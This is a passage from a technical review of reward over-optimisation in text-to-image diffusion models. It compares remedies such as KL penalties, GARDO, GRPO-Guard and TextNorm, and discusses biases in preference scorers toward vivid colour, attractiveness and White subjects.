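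Training the same generator to make pictures that compress into small files raised the Vendi score, a measure of variety, to 13.04, although many of the pictures became darker. A higher score can therefore mean that the generator has moved away from its original range of pictures, so Barceló and colleagues treat a score close to the base model's as the best result.

### Where HPSv2 and PickScore get their taste in colour

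In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied scorers' biases in inpainting, where a generator fills in a masked part of a picture. They made 16 versions of each picture, used a scorer to choose the best and worst, and trained two inpainting models on these pairs with DPO. GPT-4 then rated the results for brightness, complexity of composition, and vividness of colour.

| Inpainting model | Scorer used | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
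|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

HPSv2 led to brighter, busier and more colourful pictures with both models, though the differences were small for FLUX.1 Fill. Yuan and colleagues describe PickScore as instead favouring dim light, simple compositions and muted colours.

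To find where these preferences came from, they had GPT-4 rate the same three properties in 1,000 pairs of pictures from each scorer's training data. The table shows the average rating of the pictures people chose minus that of the pictures they rejected.

| Training data | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 (HPSv2) | +1.41 | +3.65 | +4.07 |
| Pick-a-Pic (PickScore) | +0.01 | +0.25 | −0.19 |

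This supports their explanation for HPSv2, because a scorer trained on HPDv2 would learn that vivid, detailed pictures usually win. The evidence for PickScore is weaker, because the chosen and rejected pictures in Pick-a-Pic hardly differ, which should produce a neutral scorer rather than one that favours muted colours. PickScore may seem to favour them only in comparison with HPSv2. The ratings do not include the inpainting models before training, so they can't rule this out. Retraining one scorer on pairs balanced for colour would test the explanation more directly.

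The same bias can help one generator and harm another. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, and training it on HPSv2's choices made many of them too bright and cluttered. On one benchmark, this training raised GPT-4's grade for overall quality only from 79.4 to 79.9, while training on PickScore's choices raised it to 82.7. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer pictures, and its grade was slightly higher with HPSv2's choices than with PickScore's, at 84.7 against 84.2.

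Yuan and colleagues also increased the number of candidate pictures and the amount of training. When they used HPSv2 to choose the pairs, the scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor all improved, but GPT-4's grade fell markedly in the later stages. Agreement among the four learned scorers was therefore not enough to detect the decline.

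## Which remedies for over-optimisation work

Some researchers hold that an imperfect scorer is safe to optimise if training includes a good anchor, such as a KL penalty or the distillation loss in DMDR. Others hold that an anchor only delays the damage and that the scorer itself has to improve. If an anchor only delays the damage, a generator trained with one should have deteriorated as much as a generator trained without one when both have reached the same training reward.

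Testing whether a remedy works requires a measure that was not used in training. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adopts a strict definition of reward hacking, in which a generator that maximises the training reward does worse on the true goal than the base model did. No one can compute the true goal, so researchers substitute other scorers, measures of variety or people's judgements.

### What a KL penalty changes

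With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal result of training is the reward-tilted distribution with λ = 1/β. The penalty does not correct the scorer's ranking. If the base model makes two pictures equally often and the scorer rates the worse one higher, the worse one is more likely under the tilted distribution at every β, although a larger β makes the difference smaller.

A simple calculation supports the view that the penalty mainly causes a delay. Suppose that training has no penalty, and that each update multiplies the probability of every picture by exp(η·r) and rescales the total to one. After n updates,

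p_n(x | c) ∝ p_base(x | c)·exp(n·η·r(x, c)).

This is the tilted distribution with λ = n·η. With η = 0.01, stopping after 200 updates gives exactly the same result as training to the end with β = 0.5. But real networks cannot adjust each picture's probability separately, so an update that raises the score also changes features the scorer ignores. A penalty might hold those features in place.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared training runs with and without the penalty. At similar rewards, the pictures showed similar faults. Rule-based rewards such as GenEval's led to missing or simplified backgrounds and repeated structures, while preference scorers led to recurring styles and colours. The paper concluded that the penalty mostly changes how long over-optimisation takes, but it based this on visual inspection and gave no measurements.

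He and colleagues provide figures that allow a partial check. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's reward and scored the pictures the model generated from the DrawBench prompts. Their method, GARDO, applies the penalty selectively.

| Training | Steps | GenEval | PickScore | CLIP | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.63 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
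| GRPO, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 2,000 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GRPO with GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 25.0 |
| DiffusionNFT, no penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 21.85 | 28.8 | 5.66 | 11.8 |
| DiffusionNFT, KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 22.54 | 29.1 | 11.51 | 13.9 |
| DiffusionNFT, KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 21.96 | 29.0 | 10.04 | 13.7 |
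| DiffusionNFT with GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 22.59 | 29.2 | 12.17 | 14.6 |

With GRPO, the penalty kept every unseen score above the base model's, but the generator also gained much less on GenEval, so the comparison is not at equal reward. The DiffusionNFT runs are closer to equal. As the penalised run continued from 400 to 1,200 steps, GenEval rose while PickScore and HPSv3 fell, as the delay theory predicts. But at a GenEval score of 0.90, its HPSv3 score was still 10.04, far above the unpenalised run's 5.66, though the gap in PickScore had almost closed. The remaining difference in GenEval may explain some of the HPSv3 gap, but seems too small to explain all of it.

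The penalty can also prevent useful learning. When He and colleagues trained generators to draw between one and nine objects, accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.77 without a penalty, but only to 0.56 with β = 0.01 and 0.41 with β = 0.04. When asked for ten objects, which was outside the training range, the generators reached an accuracy of 0.28 without a penalty, 0.27 with the weaker penalty and 0.09 with the stronger one.

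The evidence is less clear when the training reward is a preference scorer. For Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered the ImageReward score from 1.28 to 1.24 and raised the aesthetic score from 5.92 to 6.15, so these two scores give little reason to use the penalty. By contrast, *PRDP* reports that DDPO without a penalty learned to make similar pictures for all 45 animal names, while the PRDP method, which includes a penalty, still produced the right animals. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

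A developer also has to find the right KL weight by trial. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that a weight of 10 gave high-quality pictures with SDXL but made Stable Diffusion 1.4 break down. The smaller model worked best at 0.1. Each weight took a separate run of 32 H100 GPU-hours.

### Penalising only the doubtful pictures

GARDO rests on the idea that most high scores are deserved, so a penalty on every picture wastes learning. It looks for pictures that the training reward ranks much higher than other scorers do. For each picture in a batch, let w be the share of the other pictures that it beats on a given scorer. The uncertainty is

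U = w(training reward) − average of w(aesthetic predictor) and w(ImageReward).

Suppose a picture of a shop sign beats 95% of the batch on lettering, but only 30% on the aesthetic predictor and 40% on ImageReward. GARDO calculates its uncertainty by subtracting the average of the last two from the first, which gives 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. It applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty. This share grows or shrinks by a tenth when the average uncertainty moves outside its range over the previous 20 epochs.

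The second change is to the reference model. A fixed reference restricts the generator more as it improves, so GARDO replaces the reference with the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, and at least once every 100 updates. The third change rewards variety. If a picture has a positive advantage, GARDO multiplies that advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured using features from DINOv3, an image-recognition network. Other pictures get no such bonus, so the generator cannot earn it by making pictures that are unusual but bad.

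GARDO and unpenalised GRPO both reached a GenEval score of 0.95, but GARDO did better on every unseen scorer in the table. It scored higher than the base model on CLIP, slightly lower on PickScore and lower on HPSv3. It also drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for unpenalised GRPO.

Those three scorers are the only independent measures. He and colleagues also report better aesthetic and ImageReward scores, but GARDO uses these two scorers to select which pictures to penalise. The variety column isn't independent either, because DINOv3 is used both to calculate the training bonus and to measure variety. Even by that measure, GARDO with DiffusionNFT lost a third of the base model's variety. The study had no human judges.

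Replacing the reference removes the limit that a KL penalty normally sets. If the generator reached its target before each replacement, the first target would be p_base·exp(r/β), the second p_base·exp(2r/β), and the m-th p_base·exp(m·r/β), so the tilt could grow without limit. GARDO's protection must therefore come largely from its choice of which pictures to penalise, which depends on two other scorers being right when the training reward is wrong. In this respect, GARDO works as much by improving the scorer as by anchoring the generator. In a longer run on lettering, accuracy rose from 0.92 after 600 steps to 0.96 after 1,400, while the HPSv3 score fell slowly from 9.75 to 9.51 and was still falling at the end.

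### Repairing the clipping rule

Flow-GRPO already has a second restraint, the clip that stops one batch from moving the generator too far. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that half of it does not work. Each sampling step adds noise s·ε to the old generator's mean μ_old. Writing Δμ for μ_old − μ_θ, the logarithm of the probability ratio ρ is

log ρ = −‖Δμ‖²/(2s²) − Δμ·ε/s.

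The second term is positive as often as negative, but the first is never positive, so most ratios lie below 1. For a picture with a high score, the clip takes effect only when ρ rises above 1 + δ. Wang and colleagues found that this never happened at any sampling step in a Flow-GRPO run. The clip restrained updates away from low-scoring pictures, mostly at the last step, but did not limit updates towards high-scoring ones.

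GRPO-Guard adds the missing amount back and removes the dependence on s:

log ρ̂ = s·[log ρ + ‖Δμ‖²/(2s²)] = −Δμ·ε.

The corrected ratios spread evenly around 1 and vary by similar amounts at every step, so one clipping range works for all of them. A further weight reduces the difference in update size between steps from about twentyfold to about 2.5-fold.

Wang and colleagues trained both versions for the same number of steps with no KL penalty. They then averaged the scores from three scorers not used in training (HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, a vision-language model), scaled so that the base model's average was 1.

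| Generator and training reward | Training reward, original → GRPO-Guard | Unseen scorers, original → GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, lettering | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, lettering | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

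GRPO-Guard did better in all five comparisons, at almost equal reward. These results are the best evidence that generators with the same reward can differ in quality, and that the training method matters as well as the scorer. But even with the better update rule, the generator in the first row remained 11% below the base model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO-Guard cannot remove errors that come from the scorer.

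The PickScore row also shows a limit of unseen scorers. The original method improved the pictures' scores by an average of 16% across the three unseen scorers, yet Wang and colleagues saw distorted bodies, and faces that stayed nearly identical when the starting noise changed. The scorers could not detect this loss of variety because they rate one picture at a time.

People compared 100 pairs of pictures for each of the GenEval and lettering tasks, and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's pictures for image quality and overall. The other picture in each pair came from a generator that had already deteriorated, so this is evidence that GRPO-Guard helps, but not that people would prefer its pictures to the base model's.

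### Anchoring to a dataset

The usual KL penalty compares two networks' predictions on pictures that the trained generator makes. As training proceeds, these pictures may become unlike anything the base model learned from, and its predictions there may be a poor guide. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, blame such "unreliable penalties" for over-optimisation. Their method, DDRL, measures the divergence in the other direction, from a fixed dataset to the generator:

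KL(p_data ‖ p_θ) = E_data[log p_data(x) − log p_θ(x)].

The first term does not depend on the generator. Reducing the second term means making the dataset's pictures more probable, which is what ordinary diffusion training does. DDRL therefore adds the ordinary training loss to the reward objective and needs no reference model. ReFL also adds a loss of this kind.

The direction of the divergence matters most for variety. When a generator drops one of two equally common types of picture, the usual divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, and the same limit applies to DMD's. DDRL's divergence is already 1.61 nats when that type's share has fallen to 1%, and it grows without limit as the share approaches zero. DDRL therefore penalises the loss of a whole type of picture much more heavily, but it also makes the dataset's faults part of the target.

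DDRL has the most direct kind of evidence. NVIDIA, where much of the team works, reports that DDRL raised rewards with less hacking than the methods it was tested against, and that people preferred its output in double-blind votes, where neither voters nor organisers knew which method made which output. These votes do not share a learned scorer's errors. NVIDIA also used DDRL for Cosmos-Predict2.5, a large video generator, so the method is practical for models much larger than small test models.

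### Training fewer steps, and earlier ones

Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) restrain the generator in *iADD* by choosing which denoising steps to train. They argue for starting with a few early steps and adding more as training goes on, whereas an earlier method, B²-DiffuRL, trained only the late steps. A change at an early step affects the finished picture more, so training the same number of steps can achieve more.

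Training only a few of the sampler's steps also protects variety. The sampler maps each starting noise to a picture, and the determinant of this map's Jacobian measures how much it shrinks a region of noises when turning them into pictures. Under idealised assumptions, training a few steps provably causes less shrinkage than training all of them. During training, iADD also abandons paths that seem likely to score badly and splits promising ones into several branches.

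With Stable Diffusion 1.4, iADD reached a higher CLIP score than DDPO or B²-DiffuRL at any level of variety. Comparing methods at equal variety is fairer than comparing them at the end of training, since a method can always keep variety by learning less. As the reward increased, the other two methods' pictures became cartoonish and oversaturated, while iADD's remained photographic. This agrees with the results of late-step training in the SRPO experiments.

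### Checking a score against other prompts

Anchors treat deserved and undeserved scores in much the same way. Those who want to improve the scorer try to tell them apart. TextNorm, which Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, introduced, does this without retraining the scorer. For a prompt c₀ such as "a photo of two dogs", a language model writes similar prompts with different meanings, such as "a photo of three dogs". The scorer rates the picture against all of them, and the new score is

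r_norm(x, c₀) = exp(r(x, c₀)/τ) / Σ_j exp(r(x, c_j)/τ),

where the sum includes c₀ and τ is a temperature. A picture scores highly only if it fits its own prompt better than the alternatives.

ImageReward gave one picture 0.377 for the prompt "a deer and an orange" but 1.097 for the variant "a deer", which could happen if the orange were hard to find. It scored three other variants −0.906, 0.125 and 0.225. With τ = 1, the picture's normalised score is 0.20, the same as a random guess among five prompts. A second picture scored 1.750 for the right prompt and lower for all four variants, which gives a normalised score of 0.36.

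The formula depends only on differences between scores for the same picture, so any bonus that does not depend on the prompt cancels, as in SRPO. This includes credit for a picture's beauty.

Kim and colleagues tested TextNorm on 27,500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Three people had labelled each picture as matching its prompt or not. The study measured the chance that a matching picture outscores a non-matching one for the same prompt. PickScore reached 0.764. Normalising it with a language model's prompts raised this to 0.780, and combining it with ImageReward raised it to 0.822, so most of the gain came from adding ImageReward. Normalising with randomly chosen prompts lowered the figure to 0.641. Kim and colleagues tuned some settings on the same benchmark, which probably inflates the result a little.

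BLIP-2, a vision-language network without preference training, chose worse pictures in best-of-N selection as N grew from 16 to 64 and 256. ImageReward sometimes chose pictures in which an object was only partly visible. Annotators preferred the pictures that TextNorm chose.

The fine-tuning test is more demanding because the generator can shift towards pictures that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on 30 prompts, and three annotators compared sets of the resulting pictures. With reward-weighted fine-tuning, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on match to the prompt as the base model, ImageReward or PickScore did, and image quality was as good or slightly better. With DDPO, TextNorm's advantage on match was even larger, but image quality suffered. They suspect this is because the labels used to choose TextNorm's settings mostly concerned the match, and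 because DDPO is a stronger optimiser. TextNorm also cancels out beauty that doesn't depend on the prompt, which would lower image quality too.

Both kinds of training also included a penalty for moving away from the base model. TextNorm's results therefore show what a better scorer adds to that penalty, but they do not show that it can replace the penalty.

### Using several scorers or comparing pairs

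Combining scorers helps only as far as their errors differ. Suppose k scorers each have an error of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation c. The error of their average has variance

σ²·[c + (1 − c)/k].

With c = 0.5, two scorers reduce the error variance by a quarter, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than half. In the earlier example, where a score is quality plus an equally large error, best-of-16 raised quality by 1.25σ. Two such scorers would raise it by 1.34σ, an unlimited number by 1.45σ, and a scorer without errors by 1.77σ.

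Kim and colleagues also penalise pictures whose scores differ between scorers, by subtracting a multiple of the variance of the scores from their average. This fails when all the scorers make the same mistake, because the variance is then small. This can happen with the malformed objects in the Janus-Pro experiments.

Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval's reward together with HPSv2.1. The pictures kept the requested objects and gained fuller backgrounds and more natural compositions. But the old faults could return with long enough training, so they still recommend stopping early. Every score they report for combined training is a reward used in that training, so the evidence for better quality is again the pictures themselves. Adding rewards also slows progress on each. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method reached 0.98 on GenEval after 300 iterations with that reward alone, and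 0.92 with CLIP and HPSv2.1 added.

Pref-GRPO, another method from 2025, replaces scores with comparisons. A preference model compares the pictures in a group in pairs, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This is meant to stop GRPO from magnifying tiny score differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

Win rates alone do not guarantee this. If the preference model always ranks the earlier group of closely spaced scores (0.700, 0.675, 0.650 and 0.625) in that order, the pictures' win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Normalising these win rates gives exactly the same advantages as normalising the scores. Any improvement has to come from a model that judges two pictures side by side more accurately than it scores them separately.

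He and colleagues object that the method works only with preference models and takes too much computation. A group of 24 pictures has 276 pairs to compare. They suggest not dividing by the standard deviation instead. In their GenEval runs without a penalty, this raised the HPSv3 score from 6.73 to 6.91, still far below the base model's 9.70. Magnified differences therefore seem to be a minor cause of over-optimisation in those runs.

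### A scorer for malformed objects

Hong and colleagues found that no commonly used reward reliably penalises bent rackets and extra limbs, so they built one that does, ArtifactReward. They ask a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is the probability the model gives to "no".

They used a language model to improve the question, without retraining the model that answers it. They started with about 200 generated pictures, some clean and some with artefacts. The language model looked at pictures that were misjudged using the current question, described the problem, and rewrote the question. The procedure kept the best versions and repeated these steps. The final question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

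They then added ArtifactReward to the earlier training runs. The table gives GPT-4o's grades on WISE for the seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, without and with the new reward. Before any training, the grades were 0.55 for both realism and beauty, and 0.47 overall.

| Main reward | Realism | Beauty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Object detector | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.49 |
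| ORM | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 | 0.52 → 0.52 |

With ArtifactReward, even the generator trained on HPSv2 became considerably more realistic than the base model. Beauty fell in three of the four runs, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. For the smaller Janus-Pro, realism rose by 0.09 to 0.15, and every run also improved on a second benchmark with two other judge models.

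Training used neither WISE's prompts nor GPT-4o, so this is a fair test of whether the gain extends beyond the reward. The test is not fully independent, because the reward and the realism scores came from two different vision-language models, which may miss the same mistakes, as in Bhatnagar's tests. A human comparison would show whether the artefacts have become rarer or only harder for these models to detect.

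### Comparing the remedies with the base model

Under the strict definition of hacking, a remedy works if the trained generator is at least as good as the base model on measures unrelated to its reward. This is a better test than comparison with a badly over-optimised generator, which is easy to beat. A plain KL penalty passes in He and colleagues' GRPO runs but loses much of the reward. GARDO nearly passes while keeping the full reward. GRPO-Guard passes with FLUX.1-dev but fails with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on GenEval. These methods mostly limit losses in qualities that the reward does not measure.

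The improved scorers not only limited losses but also raised the qualities they were built to measure. Under reward-weighted fine-tuning, people preferred TextNorm's pictures to the base model's for matching the prompt, and ArtifactReward raised realism above its starting point, according to GPT-4o. In some runs, however, TextNorm with DDPO lowered image quality, and ArtifactReward lowered beauty.

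Anchors can therefore do more than delay the damage, since the update rule and the choice of penalty changed the outcome at nearly equal reward. But an anchor cannot supply information that the scorer lacks, and the best-supported approach is to combine an anchor with a better scorer. An experiment would help show how much each contributes if it trained generators to the same reward with a better scorer, a better anchor or both, and had people compare the results with the base model's pictures.

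## Whether a scorer's taste should be the target

The remedies for over-optimisation try to make a generator serve people's preferences better, but some critics object to that goal. They argue that even a scorer that perfectly predicted the average person's choices would be a poor target, because people want different pictures.

Suppose a generator draws a scene equally often in three styles: vivid, moderate and muted. Of its users, 35% like vivid pictures best, 35% like muted ones best, and both groups rank moderate pictures second. The other 30% like moderate pictures best and split evenly between the other two. Users then prefer a moderate picture to a vivid or muted one 65% of the time. A perfect Bradley-Terry scorer would give moderate pictures a score of log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 and the other two styles 0. Best-of-16 with this scorer returns a moderate picture 99.8% of the time, although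 70% of users prefer another style.

The same example also supports the case for a common taste. Nobody ranks the moderate style last, and a developer who knows nothing about a user has no better default. Users do seem to like such defaults. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people usually preferred SDXL trained on HPSv2.1 to the original model. Anyone who wants a muted picture can ask for one in the prompt.

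Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) make the critics' case in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*. They accept that a generator may follow general taste by default, so their dispute with the defenders is mostly about what happens when a user asks for something else. They also worry that users will adapt their taste to what the generator produces, an effect they call reversed alignment but do not measure.

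They also doubt that scorers capture even the average taste. About 89% of HPSv3's annotators were aged 18 to 40. Annotators qualified only if their judgements matched those of professional artists 80% of the time, and HPSv3's developers trained it only on pairs with more than 95% confidence in the annotators' agreement. This filter removes the pairs that people disagree about, where unusual tastes would be most visible.

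### Asking for an unattractive picture

Guo and colleagues tested whether a prompt can override the default. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs and picked two to four of 12 visual qualities, such as lighting, colour and emotion, for each. A language model rewrote each caption to specify the version of those qualities that annotators usually mark as bad, for example poor lighting or missing detail. Ten generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten caption.

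A large vision-language model labelled which picture in each pair better fitted the rewritten prompt. Its labels agreed well with people's (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scorers received the same pairs and the rewritten prompt.

| Scorer | Agreement with the vision-language model |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
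| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

The accuracy and F1 figures in the paper imply that the unattractive picture was the right answer in most pairs. The table therefore mainly shows how often each scorer favoured an unattractive picture that the prompt had asked for. HPSv3 usually favoured the attractive one. PickScore did about as well as GPT-5, so training on preferences does not always cause this failure. But every preference scorer did worse than CLIP and BLIP, which were not trained on preferences.

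Guo and colleagues say that HPSv3 works as its developers intended, and that the design is wrong. Their test cannot fully establish this, because they did not ask HPSv3's annotators to judge the pairs. If those annotators would have chosen the pictures that followed the prompt, HPSv3's result was an ordinary error in predicting their choices.

In a second test, Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, changing as little else as possible. Given a prompt that described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time.

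They also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, strange exposure or similar effects, and used Z-Image-Turbo to generate pictures of the same subjects without the effect. Even when the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. Their comparison of famous art with generated pictures is less convincing. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while attractive generated pictures can score between 10 and 15, but the prompts differed, so the scores are not directly comparable.

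They tested the generators by measuring how far two ratings fell from the ordinary picture to the deliberately unattractive one. A larger fall means the generator followed the prompt more closely. The second rating comes from a separate vision-language model that they trained to grade the 12 qualities.

| Generator | Reward in later training | Fall in HPSv3 score | Fall in the separate rating |
|---|---|---|---|
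| FLUX.1-dev | – | 3.17 | 1.09 |
| FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | – | 5.18 | 1.31 |
| The same with Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 4.93 | 1.26 |
| The same with Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 2.78 | 1.12 |
| Nano Banana | not stated | 9.35 | 3.26 |

The DanceGRPO version followed the prompts least well. In only about 36% of cases, its "unattractive" picture fitted the rewritten prompt better than its ordinary picture did. It also had trouble with angry, frightened and sad faces, though not with happy ones. Training on PickScore had a milder effect. It made the requested pictures prettier, but the share that fitted the rewritten prompt better was not significantly lower than the base model's.

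These results weaken the defenders' claim that users can simply ask for something else, at least for generators with strong preference training, but they don't show that every such generator has the problem. Nano Banana, a commercial Google model, makes polished pictures by default and followed the unusual prompts best. The prompts also came from a language model working through rating guidelines, so they may differ from what artists would write.

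### When people share the bias

A better scorer could correct a misreading of an unusual prompt, but it would still reproduce any bias in people's own choices, because those choices are what it predicts. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) found such a bias in how people judge faces.

Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces and told them that AI had generated every picture, though half were photographs of real people. The participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100. To rule out differences in picture quality, the researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, both when asked to judge "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018) and when asked for their aesthetic preference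 (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

To see how this could affect a leaderboard, they used the participants' choices to simulate 10,000 Elo contests. In one match-up, generated faces with an average attractiveness of 67.9 finished about 124 points ahead of real faces with an average of 34.1, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. In another, the real faces were more attractive, at 63.5 to 53.7, but the real faces led by only 12 points. The much larger attractiveness gap in the first match-up accounts for part of the difference.

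For comparison, Qwen-Image-2.0-RL gained 78 points in arena votes, and one of the scorers used in its training rewards facial attractiveness. Nobody has measured how much that scorer contributed to the gain. Arena prompts cover much more than faces. Mannering and colleagues present their simulation as evidence of a possible weakness in leaderboards and don't claim to measure its size on a real one.

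They then tested whether scorers have the same bias. Starting from 100 photographs, they used an editing network to strengthen or weaken 40 labelled features, one at a time. The correlation between the strength of the "attractive" edit and the score was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3, 0.49 for MPS and 0.30 for ImageReward. For every scorer except ImageReward, no other feature had a stronger correlation. The edits may have changed other things too, but unedited photographs gave a similar but weaker result. HPSv3's correlation with human labels of attractiveness was 0.35 on two datasets, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in its scores.

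Optimisation makes the effect much larger. Mannering and colleagues gave the small generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise, to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate network rated the faces' attractiveness from 0 to 1, and the average rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps. That network agreed with human labels 81% of the time on a two-way test, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the change is too large to be measurement error. Fine-tuning on HPSv2.1 or PickScore also made faces more attractive, as well as younger and more often female.

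As a partial remedy, they corrected each score S using the predicted attractiveness A:

Ŝ = S + β₀·A + β₁.

They chose β₀ and β₁ so that the corrected score would carry as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original. For faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. They applied the correction only to finished pictures, so it is unclear whether it would still work if a generator were trained on the corrected score.

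### Changes of race during optimisation

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), also used ReNO, but tested whether raising a score changes a person's apparent race when the prompt does not mention race. Their procedure had four stages:

1. Write neutral prompts for 15 occupations, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital".
2. For each prompt, search for starting noises that make the generator draw a person of a particular race and gender.
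3. Adjust each noise for 100 steps to raise one scorer's score.
4. Classify the person's race in the pictures from before and after the adjustment.

For the last stage, they averaged CLIP's features for each combination of race and gender, using portraits of people who had reported their own race. They assigned every generated picture to the group whose average was most similar to the picture's features. As a control, they optimised a reward that depends only on the amount of fine detail in the picture.

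| Reward | Black before, White after | Asian before, White after | White before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% | 93.2% | 99.1% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 83.7% | 96.7% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 40.1% | 86.6% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 30.6% | 78.4% |
| LAION aesthetic | 5.7% | 15.6% | 63.6% |
| Fine detail (control) | 10.4% | 15.0% | 90.3% |

The first column covers 461 pictures. When Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the HPS or ImageReward score instead of raising it, only 21% to 24% of Black subjects were classified as White. The change therefore depends on the direction of the optimisation and is not just a side effect of disturbing the noise.

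The main weakness is the classifier. It measures how similar a picture is to a group average, and people did not check its decisions. HPS is itself a fine-tuned CLIP model, so optimising it might shift CLIP's features in ways that a viewer would not notice. Such a shift cannot easily explain the result for ImageReward, because ImageReward is built on BLIP. The experiments also cover only one-step generators and an unusually direct form of optimisation, with a different weight for each scorer. The percentages therefore do not predict what selection or fine-tuning would do.

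Abdel Magid and colleagues ran a second test that did not depend on the classifier, scoring existing sets of pictures designed to differ mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". It isn't clear whether the scorers learned this from annotators who preferred pictures of White people or from which people appeared most often in the data.

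Changing scorers may only exchange one bias for another. ImageReward was the scorer least linked to attractiveness, but it had one of the strongest effects on apparent race. PickScore largely preserved Black subjects' apparent race, but optimising it led an automatic filter to mark more pictures as sexual or otherwise unsafe. The share rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

### The "AI look" and opinionated generators

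One alternative is to train a generator on a particular taste instead of an average one. Krea, a company that makes image tools, took this approach with FLUX.1 Krea, released on July 31, 2025. It built the generator with Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement, calls the model "opinionated" and says it avoids the oversaturated "AI look".

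*the rise of opinionated models* (2025), a summary of Krea's release post, describes that look as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too many blurred backgrounds, and says that developers have neglected aesthetics in favour of correctness. According to another summary, *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), Krea found that mixing different tastes in the training data brings back this look, with simple symmetrical compositions and softened textures. The team therefore chose a clear artistic direction and found that fewer than a million carefully selected examples were enough for the final stages of training.

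This is the same mechanism as in the example with three styles, where pooling everyone's choices favours a style that most people rank second. In that example, a generator that always drew vivid pictures would delight 35% of users, but the other 65% would prefer the moderate one. Generators with a strong style make most sense when users can choose among several.

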